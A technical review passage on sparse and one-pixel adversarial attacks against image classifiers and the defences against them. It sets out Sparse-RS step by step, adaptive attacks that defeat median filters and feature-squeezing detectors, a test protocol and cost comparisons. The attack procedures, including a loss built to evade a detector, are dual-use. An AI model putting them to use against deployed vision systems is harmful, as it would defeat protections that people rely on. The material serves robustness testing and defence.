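A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so the best white-box attack should succeed at least as often. If a black-box attack does clearly better, as on the sAT model, the gradients are probably leading the white-box attacks to the wrong pixels. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a model look more robust than it is.

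Suppose two grey pixels, A and B, each have a brightness of 0.5. Near that value, brightening A raises the loss by 0.2 per unit and brightening B changes nothing, so the gradient predicts a gain of 0.1 from turning A white and none from turning B white. But if B affects the loss above a brightness of 0.8, turning it white could raise the loss by 2. A gradient attack would choose A, while a random search would find B's effect as soon as it tried B in white.

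Such errors are common under pixel budgets because the attacker can change a pixel's value across its whole range. Zhong and Liu also attribute them to the return to the allowed set after each step, which often takes the attack far from the direction of the gradient. Adversarial training can add to the problem because it favours any weights that defeat a short gradient attack, including weights that hide the vulnerable pixels from the gradient without removing the vulnerability.

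Some classifiers have no usable gradient. ABS, a classifier for MNIST, runs 50 steps of gradient descent for each prediction, with 1,000 repetitions, so differentiating through the whole process takes too much computation. Its developers tested it with the black-box Pointwise attack, allowing changes to at most 12 pixels, and its error rate was 31%. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with Sparse-RS and measured 55%. For a second version, Binary ABS, the error rate rose from 23% to 51%. The new tests used only 100 images, but the increases are too large to be due to chance.

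A tester can also check for masking by computing attacks on a different model and trying them on the defended one. If these succeed more often than attacks computed on the defended model, the defended model's gradients are unreliable. Zhong and Liu found that 20-pixel changes made with Sparse-PGD on a VGG11 network also fooled a ResNet-18 in 40% to 44% of cases, although neither network had any defence.

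### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS needs only the classifier's output scores. Its version for scattered pixels works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each one of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1.
2. Restore a share α of these pixels to their original colours, and replace them with the same number of other pixels, again in random extreme colours.
3. Run the classifier. Keep the swap only if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class.
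4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, lowering α on a fixed schedule. Stop when the margin falls below zero, which means that the classifier is wrong, or after 10,000 queries.

With k = 20 and α = 0.8, the first swap replaces 16 pixels. Later swaps replace fewer, so the search moves from broad exploration to small corrections. Zhong and Liu start with α = 0.8 and use the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin. Zhong and Liu's settings worked better than the original ones, so a tester should prefer them.

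On ImageNet, with 50 pixels, Croce and colleagues used Sparse-RS to raise the error rate of a VGG network to 98.2% and that of a ResNet-50 to 95.8%. The white-box attack PGD₀ reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every image, and half of the images took 25 queries or fewer.

These networks had no defence, so many combinations of pixels worked. When few combinations work, the size of the image matters much more. Croce and colleagues calculated the expected number of queries for a simplified case, a linear classifier with black-and-white inputs and one swap at a time. If the image has d pixels and the attacker needs any k of the m most useful ones, the number is

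(d − k) · k · Σᵢ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), with i running from 0 to k − 1

This gives about 690 queries for a CIFAR-10-sized image with k = 20 and m = 120, and about 57,000 for an ImageNet-sized image with k = 200 and m = 1,200, which is far above the usual limit of 10,000. Real networks are not linear, but Zhong and Liu's measurements agree with the trend. A PGD₀-trained model for enlarged traffic-sign images scored 37.6% under Sparse-RS and 0.0% under Sparse-PGD. A black-box test alone can therefore be as misleading on large images as a white-box test alone is on small ones.

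Sparse-RS is also a poor choice for one-pixel attacks. With only one pixel to change, each query tests a random pixel in a random extreme colour. On a CIFAR-10 image, 10,000 such queries have about a 30% chance of missing any given combination. The first phase of CornerSearch tests all 8,192 combinations with fewer queries.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-AutoAttack combines the two approaches in a fixed procedure with nothing for the tester to tune. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the exact gradient, and finally Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. As soon as one attack fools the model on an image, the remaining attacks skip that image. (An appendix to Zhong and Liu's paper speaks of five attacks but lists only these three.)

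Testing 1,000 images took 148 minutes, close to the sum of the three attacks' separate running times, because the sTRADES model withstood the first two attacks on most images and so the later attacks could skip few of them. At that speed, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 25 hours. A weak model takes much less time. A sample of 1,000 images is enough for most purposes, since the margin of error for a robust accuracy of 36% is then about three percentage points.

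The result is still an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS was still finding new successes when they stopped it at 10,000 queries to save computation. A tester with more time can give Sparse-RS more queries or add a newer attack, such as Gradient-guided Random Search.

### Attacking the whole system

If the system repairs images, the attack must judge each change by the classifier's output on the repaired image. A black-box attack only has to query the complete system instead of the classifier alone. A gradient attack also has to compute or approximate the gradient of the repair step.

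In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He and colleagues made a median filter part of the network and optimised their attack through it. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The average change, measured as Euclidean distance, was 0.205 with a 2 by 2 filter and 0.214 without one, so the filter gave no protection. On MNIST, a 5 by 5 filter made the attack easier, reducing the distance from 1.38 to 0.61.

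Rounding the colours was a greater obstacle because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, He and colleagues optimised the attack on the network without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled it, and restarted from several random points. The attack again worked on every image, although on CIFAR-10 the average distance rose to 0.945.

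If a system has a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector does not flag it. Feature squeezing flags an image when simplifying it changes the classifier's output too much. Warren He and colleagues attacked an early version that used rounding and a median filter. They optimised the attack on the original and filtered images at the same time and kept only results with a low detection score. All the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean images.

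To defeat several detectors at once, He and colleagues treated "attack detected" as an additional class. Its score is

(D + 1) × the highest ordinary class score

where D is the highest detector output and is positive if any detector flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. With D = 0.5, the additional class scores 12 and wins, so the system flags the image. With D = −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. A standard attack on this extended classifier only has to avoid the right class and the additional class. Three detectors together raised the necessary distance from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still invisible. Adding detectors helped little partly because they shared weaknesses. Attacks on one detector also fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

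Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they examined with attacks tailored to each. Many of the detectors also missed attacks designed without knowledge of them. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past feature squeezing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 just by using stronger settings of known attacks.

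#### Adapting these tests to a pixel budget

He et al. measured the size of the change to an image rather than the number of pixels changed. Their attacks could alter every pixel slightly, and a median filter is much better at removing a few strong changes than many weak ones. Their results are a good reason to distrust any detector tested only against attackers who didn't know about it, but they don't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would need to change.

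A simple way to find out is to run Sparse-RS with a loss that covers both conditions:

loss = max(margin, w · (detection score − threshold))

The loss is negative only if the classifier is wrong and the score is below the threshold. The weight w keeps the two terms on a similar scale. With w = 1 and a threshold of 1.14, a candidate with a margin of −0.20 and a score of 1.40 has a loss of 0.26, so the search continues although the classifier is already wrong. A candidate with a margin of −0.05 and a score of 1.00 has a loss of −0.05 and succeeds. If the repair or the detector uses random numbers, the tester should average the loss over several runs, because one success may not be repeatable.

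Methods that locate the victim pixel need a different test. The attacker can collect several pixels that each change the classifier's output, run the defender's method on each attacked image, and submit one for which the method identifies the wrong pixels. Candidate detection found the victim pixel in 24.7% of images on average. If its successes are independent, it would find both of two workable pixels in 6% of images, and all of three in 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found 20 or more workable pixels in a typical vulnerable image, so the attacker would usually have many to choose from.

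### Defences that still lack such a test

Almost all the published evidence for one-pixel defences comes from tests in which the attacker did not know about the defence. Arvidsson and colleagues, for example, attacked the undefended network and applied the median filter afterwards. Morshed and colleagues summarise nine defences in their review, including the patch selection denoiser, the proximal gradient method, OPA2D, the autoencoder for pathology images and JPEG compression. They record the data, strengths, limitations and main results of each, but no test in which the attacker knew the defence. Until someone runs such a test, the reported rates of up to 100% are best read as upper limits.

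Most of the missing tests would be easy to run. The one-pixel attack is a black-box search, so a tester can aim it at a filter or an autoencoder without writing a new attack. Candidate detection is harder to test because it may need 400,000 classifier runs per image. Running it on all 8,192 one-pixel changes to an image would take over three billion runs, so a tester should first find the changes that fool the classifier and run the detection only on those.

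### How good the one-pixel literature is

Morshed and colleagues also rated most of the 32 studies in their review as methodologically strong and 28 as reproducible, but only two came with a complete code repository. Readers can therefore follow most of the studies but cannot easily rerun them or test the same defences against a new attack. The reviewers considered the data highly diverse in only four studies. Most relied on small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which a single pixel matters far more than in a normal photograph.

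The review has weaknesses. The reviewers say they retrieved 73 full texts, but also that they could not retrieve 25 of them. They report removing 3,647 duplicates from 3,929 search results, but only 816 of the results came from Scopus and Web of Science, so most of the duplicates would have to be repeats within Google Scholar's list. They also list gradient masking as a defence, although it only hides a weakness. The grades are the reviewers' own judgements, and the exact counts deserve some caution. But the review's general findings of small images, older networks and little shared code are consistent with the individual studies.

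#### Transformers and multimodal models

None of the 32 studies measured whether a vision transformer resists one-pixel attacks better than a convolutional network. The reviewers also found almost no standardised results for the image encoders of multimodal models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. They suggest that a transformer may dilute the effect of one pixel because it combines all the pixels of a patch into a single representation, but they stress that this is untested. They still cite transformers elsewhere in the review as one reason natural photographs are less vulnerable.

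Morshed and colleagues searched for "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack" in work published up to February 2026, so they could easily have missed studies that use terms such as "sparse" or "l0".

Two such studies involve transformers. Zhong and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on sparse attacks, and it was only slightly less robust than their residual network. A transformer can evidently learn some resistance, but this result does not show how an ordinarily trained one behaves. Deng and Zhou's single-pixel backdoor worked on almost every image, but they had tampered with the transformer's training.

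Anyone who uses a transformer or a multimodal encoder should therefore measure its robustness directly. Trying every extreme colour at every pixel takes about 400,000 runs for a 224 by 224 pixel image, which is feasible for a sample of 100 images. Deng and Zhou found that the centres of patches are more sensitive than the edges, so a tester with less computing power could start with the centres.

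### A test protocol

Before testing, the developer has to decide what the attacker can control. Morshed and colleagues point out that blur, sensor noise and compression can weaken a single altered pixel before it reaches the classifier. They recommend using digital attacks to test software that receives image files, and adding physical attacks for camera-based systems.

The steps below start with the checks that take the least work. If step 2 fails, the attack needs fixing before its results count. The other steps can reveal a weakness in the defence or in the earlier evidence for it.

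| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the system | Set the pixel budget, thresholds and repair settings. Measure clean accuracy and the false alarm rate on new images. | The defence rejects or misclassifies too many clean images to be useful. |
| 2. Check the attack | Raise the budget step by step until the attacker may change every pixel. | Robust accuracy stops falling well above zero. |
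| 3. Test single pixels | Try all eight extreme colours at every pixel, then search other colours at the most sensitive positions. | Accuracy is clearly lower than under the usual differential evolution attack. |
| 4. Test scattered pixels | Run Sparse-AutoAttack at several budgets on at least 1,000 images, and record the result of each component. | Sparse-RS fools the model on many images that withstood both versions of Sparse-PGD, a sign of gradient masking. |
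| 5. Test clusters | Allow patches and rows that fit within the same budget, with attack settings tuned for each shape. | Accuracy is lower than for scattered pixels, so step 4 overstated it. |
| 6. Attack the complete system | Repeat steps 3 to 5 through the repair step and the detector, with a loss that covers both. | Many attacks now produce a wrong answer without a flag, although the defence stopped unaware attackers. |
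| 7. Increase the effort | Use ten times as many queries, more restarts, and attacks prepared on other models. | Accuracy keeps falling, so the earlier figure was only a loose upper limit. |
| 8. Change the setting | Repeat the test on larger images and on the type of network that the system will use. Release the code and the trained model. | The protection disappears, or other researchers cannot reproduce it. |

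## Comparing detection with adversarial training and choosing between them

The best published result for candidate detection is a localisation rate of 30.1%, and sTRADES, a form of adversarial training, has a robust accuracy of 61.7%. These figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things under different conditions.

| | Candidate detection, 30.1% | sTRADES, 61.7% |
|---|---|---|
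| What the figure counts | Successfully attacked images in which one of five guesses is the victim pixel | All test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack |
| Pixel budget | 1 | 20 |
| Attack | Black-box, one target class, unaware of the defence | White-box and black-box, any wrong class, aimed at the retrained model |
| Network | VGG-16 | PreActResNet-18 |

Wang, Cai and colleagues report that their one-pixel attack succeeded on 17.3% of images. Their undefended VGG-16 network, which had a clean accuracy of 93.4%, therefore had a robust accuracy of about 76%. This is higher than 61.7% because changing one pixel to reach one target class is a much weaker attack than changing 20 pixels to reach any wrong class.

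### A common scale

For an operator, every input ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or a rejection. If q is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, C the share of clean inputs that get a correct answer and R the share of attacked inputs that do, then

share correct = (1 − q) · C + q · R

The same formula gives the share of rejections, and the remaining inputs get wrong answers. Rejections should be counted separately because how much harm they do depends on the application. A program that sorts photographs can leave one unsorted, but a car approaching a road sign needs an answer.

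An operator who wants a single number can put a price c on each rejection, with a wrong answer costing 1:

loss = share wrong + c · share rejected

*ATRO* (2020) trains two-class classifiers using such a penalty for rejecting an input, with c between 0 and 1/2. At 0, the classifier could reject every input without penalty. Above 1/2, guessing by coin toss would incur a lower penalty on average than rejecting. With ten equally likely classes, the upper limit rises to 0.9.

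### How much a located pixel is worth

Suppose an attacker alters every input, the attack succeeds on 17.3% of them, and candidate detection finds the victim pixel in 30.1% of the successful attacks. If repairing the pixel always restores the right answer, the defence recovers

0.173 × 0.301 = 5.2% of all inputs

This is an upper limit, based on the best of five runs. The average run would recover 4.3%, and trigger detection would recover 1.6%. An untargeted attack leaves more to recover. At the 31.4% success rate that Su and colleagues measured on VGG16, the limit would be 9.5% if localisation worked equally well.

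The defence corrects fewer answers as attacks become rarer, while the damage to clean images does not shrink. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the defence recovers at most five correct answers per 100,000 inputs. If replacing the suspected pixels caused errors on 0.1% of clean inputs, it would lose about 100. At that error rate, the defence corrects more answers than it spoils only when more than about 2% of inputs are attacks.

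### When retraining pays

Retraining costs some clean accuracy, L, and gains some robust accuracy, G. It increases the share of correct answers if q · G is greater than (1 − q) · L, which means

q > L / (L + G)

In Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiments, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% against 20-pixel attacks. Training with sTRADES lowered clean accuracy to 89.8% and raised robust accuracy to 61.7%. Retraining therefore raises overall accuracy if more than 4.1 / (4.1 + 61.7), or about 6.2%, of inputs carry a 20-pixel attack.

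The table repeats the calculation for other attacks and training methods. The last row uses the one-step method of Zhong and colleagues.

| Training | Attack | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | 10 scattered pixels | 4.1 | 71.1 | 5.5% |
| sTRADES | 15 scattered pixels | 3.6 | 63.7 | 5.3% |
| sTRADES | 20 scattered pixels | 4.1 | 61.7 | 6.2% |
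| sTRADES | Two 3 × 3 patches | 4.1 | 45.0 | 8.4% |
| sTRADES | One 5 × 5 patch | 4.1 | 25.0 | 14.1% |
| Trained on 5 × 5 patches | One 5 × 5 patch | 4.4 | 54.2 | 7.5% |
| Fast-LS-l₀ | 20 scattered pixels | 11.4 | 63.0 | 15.3% |

For one-pixel attacks, we can estimate the break-even point only roughly. If the attack succeeds on 33% of the images that the ordinary network classifies correctly, the rate Vargas and Su found for their ResNet, the ordinary network's accuracy falls to 63%. The accuracy of sTRADES under such an attack lies between 71.6% and 89.8%, which puts the break-even point between 13% and 32%. Retraining is therefore much harder to justify against one-pixel attacks alone.

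These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The two networks differ only in their training. In fact, the ordinary one is a ResNet-18 and the other a PreActResNet-18, which has the same depth but a different order of operations. Part of the 4.1 points may come from this difference.
- Real attackers are as strong as Sparse-AutoAttack. Against weaker ones, the ordinary network would do better and retraining would gain less.
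- All errors do equal harm. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, retraining with sTRADES pays only if an error caused by an attacker does at least 66 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is conceivable for a door lock with face recognition.

On ImageNet-100, retraining cost no clean accuracy in the small test sample, so it would pay at any share of attacks.

### Detectors on the same scale

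Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs carry a 20-pixel attack. The table compares sTRADES with a detector that rejects 98% of the attacked images and 4.9% of the clean ones. Feature squeezing achieved these rates against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changed 19 pixels on average. The comparison assumes that the detector is added to the ordinary network used in Zhong and Liu's experiments, and that it is equally likely to reject a clean image whether the network classifies it correctly or not.

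| Defence | Attacker | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 8,451 | 1,549 | 0 |
| Detector | Unaware of it | 8,037 | 542 | 1,421 |
| Detector | Always evades it | 8,037 | 1,522 | 441 |
| sTRADES | Knows the model | 8,699 | 1,301 | 0 |

If the attacker doesn't know about the detector, the detector is better than sTRADES when a rejection is less than about 0.53 times as harmful as a wrong answer. The detector is worse against an attacker who always evades it, however little harm a rejection does. The choice depends at least as much on what the attacker knows as on the published detection rate.

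### Is detection really easier?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the two tasks are almost equally hard if computing time doesn't matter, even though detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input.

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an image if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a distance ε. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that always answers:

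1. Run the detector on the received image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, the clean original lies within the search area, so the search will find at least one image that the detector accepts. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from the received image and therefore at most ε from the original. Within that distance the detector accepts no wrong answers, so the new classifier is robust to changes of up to ε/2.

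The proof holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of differing pixels satisfies it, so a detector for 2k changed pixels implies a classifier for k changed pixels. A one-pixel detector doesn't imply a classifier that withstands even one changed pixel, because half a pixel rounds down to zero and the search can't change any pixels. Error-correcting codes behave the same way, since a single check bit shows that one bit of a message has flipped but not which one.

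A reliable one-pixel detector could thus be much easier to build than a classifier that resists one-pixel attacks. Detectors for larger budgets deserve more suspicion. Tramèr gives a lower limit for the robust accuracy that a detector's published figures imply:

1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + clean error rate)

With feature squeezing's 4.9% and 2%, and a clean error rate of 5.2%, this gives 87.9%. If the detector stopped every 20-pixel attack at that rate, a classifier with 87.9% robust accuracy at ten pixels would exist. The sTRADES model reached 71.6%. A newer ConvNeXt had 78.6% at 20 pixels and should do at least as well at ten, so 87.9% is possible, but it would be remarkable for a median filter. More likely, the detector fails against attackers who know about it, as an early version did in tests by He and colleagues.

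Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, using attacks that limit the size of the change instead of the number of pixels. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose claims implied a robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet, where the best classifier reached 54%.

The argument has a gap because the search in step 2 is far too slow for most detectors. A slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one, in which case a detector could work as claimed without a breakthrough in practical classification. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation.

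The search could be practical for very small budgets. Suppose a detector resists two-pixel attacks and rejects a CIFAR-10 image. The defender can replace each of the image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, with the median of its neighbours, without knowing which pixel the attacker changed. If the attacker changed only one pixel, any version the detector accepts differs from the original in at most two pixels, so its label must be right.

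#### From classifier to detector

Tramèr's second theorem, the converse of the first, turns a classifier that resists k changed pixels into a detector for 2k changed pixels. The detector rejects an image if changing up to k of its pixels could alter its label. Certificates make this check practical. Randomised ablation has a median certified radius of eight pixels on MNIST. If the system answers only when it can certify eight pixels, then for at least half of the test images, no attack on up to 16 pixels can produce an accepted wrong answer, apart from a small risk of sampling errors. But the system also rejects every clean image that lacks an eight-pixel certificate.

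#### Patches

Tramèr points out that the proof doesn't work for patches measured by their size. An image with a patch in the top left corner and an image with one in the bottom right each differ from the original by a single patch, but no single patch of that size turns one image into the other. Zhong and Liu instead measure clustered attacks by the smallest number of patches that covers all the changed pixels, which does obey the triangle inequality. A detector robust to two 3 by 3 patches therefore implies a classifier robust to one.

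### Tests on the same images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested detectors and retrained models on the same images, including under sparse attacks. Their own method, CCAT, trains a network to be unsure about attacked images so that the system can reject answers with low confidence. For an image that an attack has changed by δ, the training label is a mixture:

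λ · true label + (1 − λ) · equal probability for every class, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))¹⁰

‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value, and ε is the limit on that change in training. With ten classes, if the largest change is a tenth of ε, λ is 0.35 and the target probability for the true class is 41%. If it is half of ε, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 10% for every class.

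The table shows the error rates under sparse attacks with a budget of 10. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Every system could reject images, using a threshold that rejected at most 1% of the clean images the system classified correctly.

| System | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images only | 72.3% | 89.4% |
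| Adversarial training, half clean images | 74.4% | 73.6% |
| TRADES, larger network | 36.9% | – |
| LID detector | 47.0% | 41.6% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 49.8% | 41.5% |
| CCAT | 23.0% | 3.5% |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and training a model to reject attacks performed best. However, none of the retrained models were trained on sparse attacks, so the table doesn't show how well sTRADES would do. The attacks were also weak by current standards. One of them limited the number of changed colour values instead of pixels, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified about 15% of the images correctly, compared with 0.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack at ten pixels. The attacks on the two detectors were not designed to evade detection, so the detectors' error rates are probably too low.

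Stutz and colleagues count an error only when an attack produces a wrong answer that is not rejected. For CCAT on CIFAR-10, the remaining 77% or so therefore includes both correct answers and rejections.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can try to make it reject every input. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show that changing each pixel by at most 2% of the brightness range was enough to make CCAT reject 99.3% of the MNIST test images.

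Chen and colleagues penalize rejections according to the size of the change. In one version, rejecting a change of up to 5% of the attacker's limit counts as a full error, and rejecting a larger one carries no penalty. If the attacker can change up to 20 pixels, the equivalent rule would penalize rejecting clean images and one-pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, under stronger attacks that could alter every pixel slightly, the 5% rule raised CCAT's loss from 0.72 to 1.00, the maximum.

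Their own method, CPR, adds a consistency check to an adversarially trained model. It runs a short attack on each received image and rejects the image if the model's prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES model had a loss of 0.43 with CPR, compared with 0.50 when it rejected low-confidence predictions instead. Both versions rejected about 5% of the clean images they would have classified correctly, and the attacks took the check into account. This is good evidence that adding detection to adversarial training can help, although not yet for sparse attacks.

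### Combining defences

A detector can also cancel the benefit of retraining. The sTRADES model correctly classifies 617 of 1,000 attacked images with the altered pixels still in place. A detector that looks for odd pixels would flag most of these too, and so reject correct answers. Feature squeezing works better with retraining because it reacts to changes in the classifier's output. It flagged only 22% of failed attacks in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

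The next table applies that rate to the same 10,000 inputs. It also includes an arrangement in which the ordinary network classifies unflagged images and the sTRADES model classifies flagged ones.

| Arrangement | Attacker | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, flagged images rejected | Unaware of the detector | 8,167 | 881 | 952 |
| sTRADES, flagged images rejected | Always evades the detector | 8,167 | 1,256 | 577 |
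| Ordinary network, flagged images go to sTRADES | Unaware of the detector | 9,038 | 962 | 0 |
| Ordinary network, flagged images go to sTRADES | Always evades the detector | 8,433 | 1,567 | 0 |

If the attacker is unaware of the detector, rejecting flagged images prevents 420 wrong answers compared with sTRADES alone, but causes 952 rejections. If the attacker evades it, the detector prevents only 45 wrong answers and still causes 577 rejections, most of them false alarms.

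Sending flagged images to the sTRADES model gives the most correct answers against an unaware attacker. Only 4.9% of clean images go to the less accurate model, so clean accuracy falls by just 0.2 points and the break-even share of attacks drops from about 6% to 0.3%. An attacker who evades the detector faces the ordinary network, so this suits an operator who mainly expects ready-made attacks. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and the calculation assumes flagged clean images are no harder to classify than others.

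Adding a second detector is seldom worthwhile when attacks are rare. Suppose two detectors with independent errors each catch 95% of attacks and flag 1% of clean images. Among 100,000 inputs with 100 attacks, rejecting an image if either detector flags it catches about five more attacks than one detector alone, but adds 989 false alarms. Rejecting an image only if both flag it catches 90 attacks and leaves ten false alarms. Real detectors will do worse, because the same bright speck in a clean image can set off both.

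Adversarial training can also reduce how many clean images a consistency check rejects. A sparse version of CPR would reject any image whose predicted class a one-pixel change can alter. It would reject about 60% of clean images on the ordinary VGG16 network that Zhao and colleagues tested, but 14.0% and 9.7% on their two ResNet18 models trained against small changes to the whole image.

### Choosing by circumstance

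In many situations, one practical constraint largely determines whether a defender uses detection or adversarial training. A defender who is free to choose can start from the break-even calculation.

| Circumstance | Start with | Measure before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the weights | A median filter or a detector in front of the model | Clean accuracy of the complete system, and its accuracy when the attacker knows about the defence |
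| No budget to retrain | A public robust model, or one-step training | Robust accuracy at the expected pixel budget |
| People can review flagged images | A detector, with its threshold set by the reviewers' capacity | False alarms per day on the system's own images |
| A guarantee is required | A certified classifier that rejects uncertified answers | Share of clean images with a correct, certified answer at the required radius |
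| Attacks may be patches | Training on patches | Robust accuracy for patch sizes and shapes not used in training |

If the defender has no access to the model's weights, the choice of detector depends on what the model returns. Feature squeezing needs class probabilities, while a detector based on pixel statistics needs only the image. If the model returns only a label, the defender can still compare the labels it gives before and after the image is filtered.

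Adversarial training can be feasible on a small budget. One-step training on CIFAR-10 takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, and someone who can't train at all may find a suitable public model. Zhong and Liu tested one such model, a large WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 against changes of limited Euclidean length. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% and its robust accuracy at ten pixels was 43.1%, both higher than the ordinary ResNet-18's, but its robust accuracy fell to 10.2% at 20 pixels.

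If people review the flagged images, their time limits how many false alarms the detector can raise. A team that can check 500 of 100,000 images a day needs a false alarm rate below 0.5%, which is lower than most published rates for sparse-attack detectors on colour images.

The case for retraining over detection is clearest for patches. Median filters and AEPecker, the detector based on inpainting, tend to miss large connected groups of altered pixels. Training on 5 by 5 patches instead of scattered pixels roughly doubled robust accuracy against such patches and barely changed clean accuracy.
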